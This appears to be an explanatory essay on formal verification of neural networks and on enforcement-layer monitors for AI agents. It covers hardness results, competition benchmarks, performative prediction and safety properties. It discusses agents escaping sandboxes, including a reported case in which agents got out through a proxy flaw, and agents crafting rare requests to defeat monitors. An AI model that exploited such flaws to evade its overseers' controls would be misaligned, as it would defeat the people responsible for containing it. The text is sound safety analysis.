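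To prove a violation, a verifier needs only one input that causes it. Yoshinori Watanabe states both directions as a proposition and tests them on two small networks, where any output above zero counts as a violation. For the safe network, the first pass showed only that the largest output was between −0.05 and 0.99, and the proof took 31 boxes. For the unsafe network, a single input was enough. He also wrote the proposition in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but the August paper reports that Lean had not checked the file because his sandbox blocked the server that supplies the software. This is little reason to doubt the written argument, which is only a few lines long.

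### What the hardness results rule out

Once a verifier fixes which ReLU units are active (giving an output above zero), the network is linear and easy to check. But $n$ units allow up to $2^n$ combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. A violation is quick to confirm given the input that causes it, but no known method finds violations quickly in every network, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

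Verifying a network is hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. An input of 1 means that a statement is true, and 0 means that it is false. For the condition "A or B or not C", we add the unit $\mathrm{relu}(x_C-x_A-x_B)$, which gives 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. For each input between 0 and 1, we also add $\mathrm{relu}(x)-2\,\mathrm{relu}(x-0.5)$, which is zero only when $x$ is exactly 0 or 1. The sum of these terms can reach zero only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

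Some networks can be verified even though verification is hard in the worst case. Katz and colleagues studied 45 networks for a prototype system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding. Each network had 300 ReLU units, and each unit could be active or inactive, which allows about $10^{90}$ combinations. The researchers still proved several properties, including that the system never reports the all-clear when another aircraft is close and on a collision course. Their method could ignore many of the units, and it considered a unit's two cases separately only when it had to.

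Programs that can run forever are a more serious obstacle. By *Rice's theorem*, no program can decide, for every other program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies this to AI, and we can adapt its argument to the sandbox. Suppose a checker could always determine whether an agent would ever leave its sandbox. For any program, we could build an agent that simulates the program and logs in to an outside server if the simulation finishes. The checker would then reveal whether the program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for all programs, so the checker cannot exist.

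The argument fails for a network of fixed size with bounded inputs. If its inputs are $L$ bits long, the question is decidable because a developer could in principle try all $2^L$ of them. For 1,000 bits, there are about $10^{301}$ inputs, too many to try in practice. Melo and colleagues point out that the question becomes undecidable again when an agent calls the network in an unlimited loop, and that limiting the number of steps makes it decidable. They also stress that Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs. A developer needs only one useful agent with a proof, and can build it from parts that make the proof possible.

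#### Broader claims of impossibility

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that no procedure can be fast, approve every aligned system, and never approve a misaligned one. Part of the argument relies on the NP-completeness result and Rice's theorem. Agarwal acknowledges that undecidability does not apply to deployed language models, which have fixed context windows and finite precision.

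The other part is the claim that a fast verifier can examine only finitely many inputs, and that an aligned and a misaligned system could agree on all of them. This claim is weaker because it assumes that the verifier has access only to outputs. In Agarwal's example, a classifier answers 1 when its input exceeds $\theta$, and it counts as aligned if $\theta$ is at most 0.05. Anyone who can read $\theta$ can check this with one comparison.

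Agarwal also applied interval bounds to a network with 32 hidden units. The bounds proved the requirement on boxes covering up to 49% of the intended region, but were inconclusive on boxes covering 64% or more. Agarwal takes this to confirm the theorem. However, the first pass on $g$ was also inconclusive, and one split was enough to resolve it, so the experiment may show only that a single pass gives loose bounds.

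In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that one fixed, finite system is decidable, but proves that no algorithm can determine, for every self-modifying system, whether a safety property will survive the next change. A developer can still require a new proof before each change takes effect. This would block some safe changes because they lack a proof, and it works only if the agent has no other way to modify itself.

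Gumbau Mezquita adds that a supervisor capable of auditing a general AI would itself be a general AI, so it would need a supervisor too. This argument doesn't account for the difference between finding a proof and checking one. Finding the right way to split a region may take great ability, but a simple program can check the resulting list of boxes and bounds.

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) generalizes from the worst case to the whole field. It describes perfect safety through machine learning as "logically impossible" and concludes that no system can be both AI and safety-critical. The collision-avoidance proofs are a counterexample to this general conclusion. They establish exact properties of networks intended for a safety-critical job, although they do not show that the whole aircraft is safe.

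### The networks that verifiers can handle

An annual competition measures the practical limits of verification. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a violation in 1,182. The runner-up, which its developers created in two months with an AI coding agent, settled 3,108. These percentages depend on the choice of questions, and a deliberately simple tool settled 46% of them.

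The networks and regions varied widely.

| Networks entered in 2026 | Parameters | Region |
|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to between one and all 150,528 input values of an image |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 to every input value of an image |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight measurements |
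| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state in a bounded range, described by two to six numbers |

The regions specified for the largest network are very close to particular images, while the requirements that cover a whole range of states apply to much smaller networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that VGGNet16 was also in the previous year's competition, which the same tool won. A language model with a trillion parameters is about 7,000 times as large as VGGNet16 and more than 10 million times as large as the vision transformers, which are closer to it in design. The team that entered the transformers had also made them shallower and narrower than usual so that verifiers could handle them.

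How hard a network is to verify depends on its size and on how it represents its function. One set of questions in the 2026 competition came from a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. Conversely, developers can train networks that are easy to verify.

Training a network to make proofs possible can reduce its accuracy. One entrant trained image classifiers this way. A network trained for changes of up to 2/255 classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, and a verifier could prove that 66.0% would still be classified correctly after any such change. For changes of up to 8/255, these figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Even with networks trained this way, about 5% of 60,000 questions took longer than 1,000 seconds.

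Verifiers also contain bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in 2026, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. Many verifiers also analyze the network as if its arithmetic were exact, but computers round numbers when they run it, so an output very close to the limit can fall on one side in the analysis and the other when the network runs. Ladner and colleagues would like to eventually require verifiers to produce proofs that another program can check.

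### Stating the region

A proof does not cover inputs outside its region. The small network with $a=1$ and $b=1$ stays within its limit of 5 everywhere in $[2,3]$, but exceeds it once the input passes 3.25. If a developer chooses the region badly, the network can be unsafe even though the proof is correct.

Experts can describe a region for aircraft with ranges of distances, speeds and angles, but describing one for text is much harder. One set of questions in the 2026 competition concerned small classifiers that recognize certain sentences, such as a user asking a chatbot whether it is human. The designers took a sentence, generated variants with the same meaning and converted each variant into 30 numbers. Their region was the smallest box containing all these points. A verifier can prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in that box. But another way of asking the question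 may fall outside the box. The proof also does not cover the separate model that turns sentences into numbers.

There is no agreed way to describe "leaves the sandbox" as a set of inputs. For the toy agent, a developer could choose all files that contain "password=" followed by 16 characters. That region is exact, but it omits a password in a screenshot, one split between two files, and a note that the password is the same as last month's. The developer could instead include every possible text, but some texts contain the user's permission to log in, so the developer would also have to define exactly what counts as permission.

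A "never" requirement also covers what happens after each action, so its proof needs a description of how the environment responds. The control problems in the competition include such a description, which lets a verifier show that every safe state leads to another safe state, so a system that starts safe stays safe. In one set of questions, the description was a small network trained to approximate the motion of a quadrotor drone, so the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as the approximation is accurate. A similar proof for the toy agent would need a description of the operating system, the proxy, and every outside server the agent might reach.

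Yoshinori Watanabe recognizes that verification cannot identify which region matters.

### When the model changes what it meets

The relevant region can also depend on the model. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and co-authors introduced the term *performative prediction* for models whose use changes the data they later receive. For example, a traffic forecast can send drivers onto the road it predicted would be empty. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data its use produces. Perdomo and co-authors proved that repeated retraining converges to such a model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond only weakly to changes in the model.

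How strongly users respond to a proof matters too. Suppose a developer proves an agent safe for inputs up to $R$, and users then trust it with harder tasks whose inputs reach $2+0.5R$. Starting from 3, the largest input rises to 3.5, 3.75 and 3.875 in successive rounds, and approaches 4. The small network with $b=1$ would be safe at first but would exceed its limit after one round. A developer who anticipated this could ask for a proof on $[2,4]$ from the start. If the inputs instead reached $1+R$ after each round, they would eventually leave any fixed region.

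*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) extends the idea to the requirements. Using AI may change people's preferences and values, so the standard by which they judge it may also change.

#### Why this undermines the theory of a fixed distribution

In singular learning theory, the learning coefficient comes from the average loss gap $K$, and the theory needs $K$ to be *analytic* (given by a power series near each point). A moving region can break this condition. Suppose the small network has $a=1$ and $b\ge 0$, the correct response is $x$, and networks with larger $b$ receive larger inputs, spread evenly over $[0,\,1+b]$. If the noise again has standard deviation $\sigma$,

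$$K(b)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } b\le 0.5,\\[4pt] \dfrac{b^2(b-0.5)^3}{6\sigma^2(1+b)} & \text{if } b>0.5.\end{cases}$$

An analytic function that is zero on an interval is zero everywhere it is analytic, so this $K$ is not analytic at $b=0.5$.

For ReLU networks whose bends can move, $K$ can fail to be analytic even when the input distribution is fixed. This contradicts Yoshinori Watanabe's argument that such failures begin when the support depends on the model, and that $K$ stays analytic if the distribution is fixed. For example, if $f(x)=x+b\,\mathrm{relu}(x-t)$ and inputs are spread evenly over $[0,1]$, then $K=b^2(1-t)^3/(6\sigma^2)$ for $t$ between 0 and 1, and zero for larger $t$, so it is not analytic at $t=1$.

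The theory predicts an expected extra loss of about $\lambda/n$ on the next example from the same source. If releasing the trained model changes that source, the prediction doesn't cover the new distribution. Whether a requirement is off-support can also change between versions of a model.

Part of Proposition 1 still holds. If the environment reacts only to what an agent does, then two agents that act identically in every situation the first one reaches will reach the same situations and produce the same data. Nobody could tell from those data that one of them would misuse a password neither has found.

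### Rules that a monitor can enforce

A developer can avoid describing the region by checking actions when the agent tries to take them. In *The Off-Support Barrier*, Yoshinori Watanabe proposes putting exact rules, such as "no outbound network", into an enforcement layer, the software and hardware that block actions whatever the model outputs. Training would then shape dispositions that depend on context, such as preferring legitimate solutions. He argues that enforcement guarantees a rule is followed without relying on the model's dispositions, whereas training only makes compliance more likely.

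Melo and colleagues describe a simple version. A separate program judges each output and replaces any output that fails with a harmless one:

$$\text{action taken}=\begin{cases}\text{the model's action} & \text{if the rule allows it,}\\ \text{a harmless default} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the judging program works correctly, the rule holds for every value of $w$. The data still can't be used to tell the safe model from its unsafe twin, but this rule holds for both. Nobody has to list the inputs either. For example, a ban on connecting to unapproved addresses applies whether a password is in a screenshot or a file.

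Computer science has an exact account of which rules suit this approach. In 1977 Leslie Lamport distinguished *safety properties*, which require that something bad never happens, from *liveness properties*, which require that something good eventually happens. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider made the definition of safety precise in 1985. They treated a property as a set of allowed runs, where a run is an endless sequence of states. A property is a safety property if every forbidden run has a finite beginning that no continuation can redeem:

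$$\sigma\notin P\;\Rightarrow\;\exists i\;\forall\tau:\;\sigma_{1\ldots i}\,\tau\notin P.$$

Here $P$ is the set of allowed runs, $\sigma$ is the forbidden run, $\sigma_{1\ldots i}$ is its first $i$ states, and $\tau$ is any continuation.

In 2000 Schneider considered monitors that observe a program's steps and stop it when the next step would break a rule. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. They cannot enforce every safety property, because a monitor may be unable to see the relevant step, recognize a violation or stop the program in time.

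| Requirement | Can a monitor of this kind enforce it? |
|---|---|
| The agent never connects to an unapproved address | Yes, if the monitor sees every connection before it opens |
| The agent eventually answers every request | No, because an answer could always come later |
| In the long run, fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers are abusive | Not directly, because later answers could bring the rate down |
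| The agent's public answers do not depend on private files | No, because this compares runs with different files |
| The agent prefers legitimate solutions | No, unless someone supplies an exact definition |

This formal sense of "safety" does not depend on the training data. "No answer is ever abusive" is a safety property even when the training distribution covers the inputs it applies to, and a requirement about inputs outside that distribution need not be a safety property.

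The definition also explains why a monitor should apply rules about actions rather than try to predict harm. The monitor can compare an address with a list, but it may be unable to determine what a connection will eventually lead to. Großmann cites a 2021 proof by Manuel Alfonseca and co-authors that no general procedure can decide whether an action by a sufficiently expressive system will cause harm. However, exact rules only approximate the real requirement. An agent can do harm through an approved address, for example by uploading malicious software to it, and a stricter list would block useful work.

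Many important requirements fall between Yoshinori Watanabe's two categories. Whether a login is authorized depends on what the user meant, but a layer outside the model can enforce the simpler rule that a person must approve every new credential. The rule delays some harmless logins until someone responds, and it is only as reliable as the person giving approval.

Developers could instead use a learned classifier as the monitor, but that brings back the problem of behaviour outside the training distribution. Großmann also reports that Sarah Ball and co-authors constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) likewise studies the limits of filters with bounded computing power. Worst cases matter more for filtering than for verification, because developers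 can choose a network that is easy to verify, but attackers can pick prompts that are hard to filter.

### Errors in the enforcement layer

An enforcement layer guarantees a property only if the layer itself works, including on inputs that nobody has tested. Two versions of a proxy can pass all the same tests and still differ on one unusual request. This was a practical problem in the Hugging Face attack, where, according to Yoshinori Watanabe, the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in a proxy that was supposed to supply only software packages.

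Random testing is especially weak evidence when a capable agent is looking for flaws. A million random tests would almost certainly miss a flaw that only one request in a billion triggers, but an agent that understands the software may be able to construct that request. The layer's inputs then depend on the agent, and fixing one flaw changes what the agent tries next.

The layer does have an advantage over the model because people can write it as a small program with an exact specification. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that the C code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, meets its specification. No comparable proof exists that a large language model meets a requirement like "never leave the sandbox". But the seL4 proof assumed that the hardware and compiler worked correctly, and a proof of this kind also depends on the specification. If a specification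 requires a proxy to approve connections by the hostname a program supplies, a correct proxy will still allow a connection that gives a false hostname.

Developers can also reduce the amount of software that has to be correct. If a task needs no network access, they can supply everything it needs in advance and leave the machine offline. The rule then holds because the machine has no connection, and no proxy has to interpret the agent's requests.

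Yoshinori Watanabe writes that enforcement layers "make the worst cases impossible". That is true only of cases that the rule covers and the layer blocks. For the rest, the model's dispositions still matter. If an agent tries to break out in one task in 1,000, and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, it escapes in one task in a million. But if it tries only after it has found a working flaw, every attempt succeeds, and it escapes in one task in 1,000. Training can reduce the number of attempts, but a developer who multiplies the two rates as if they were independent may greatly underestimate the risk.
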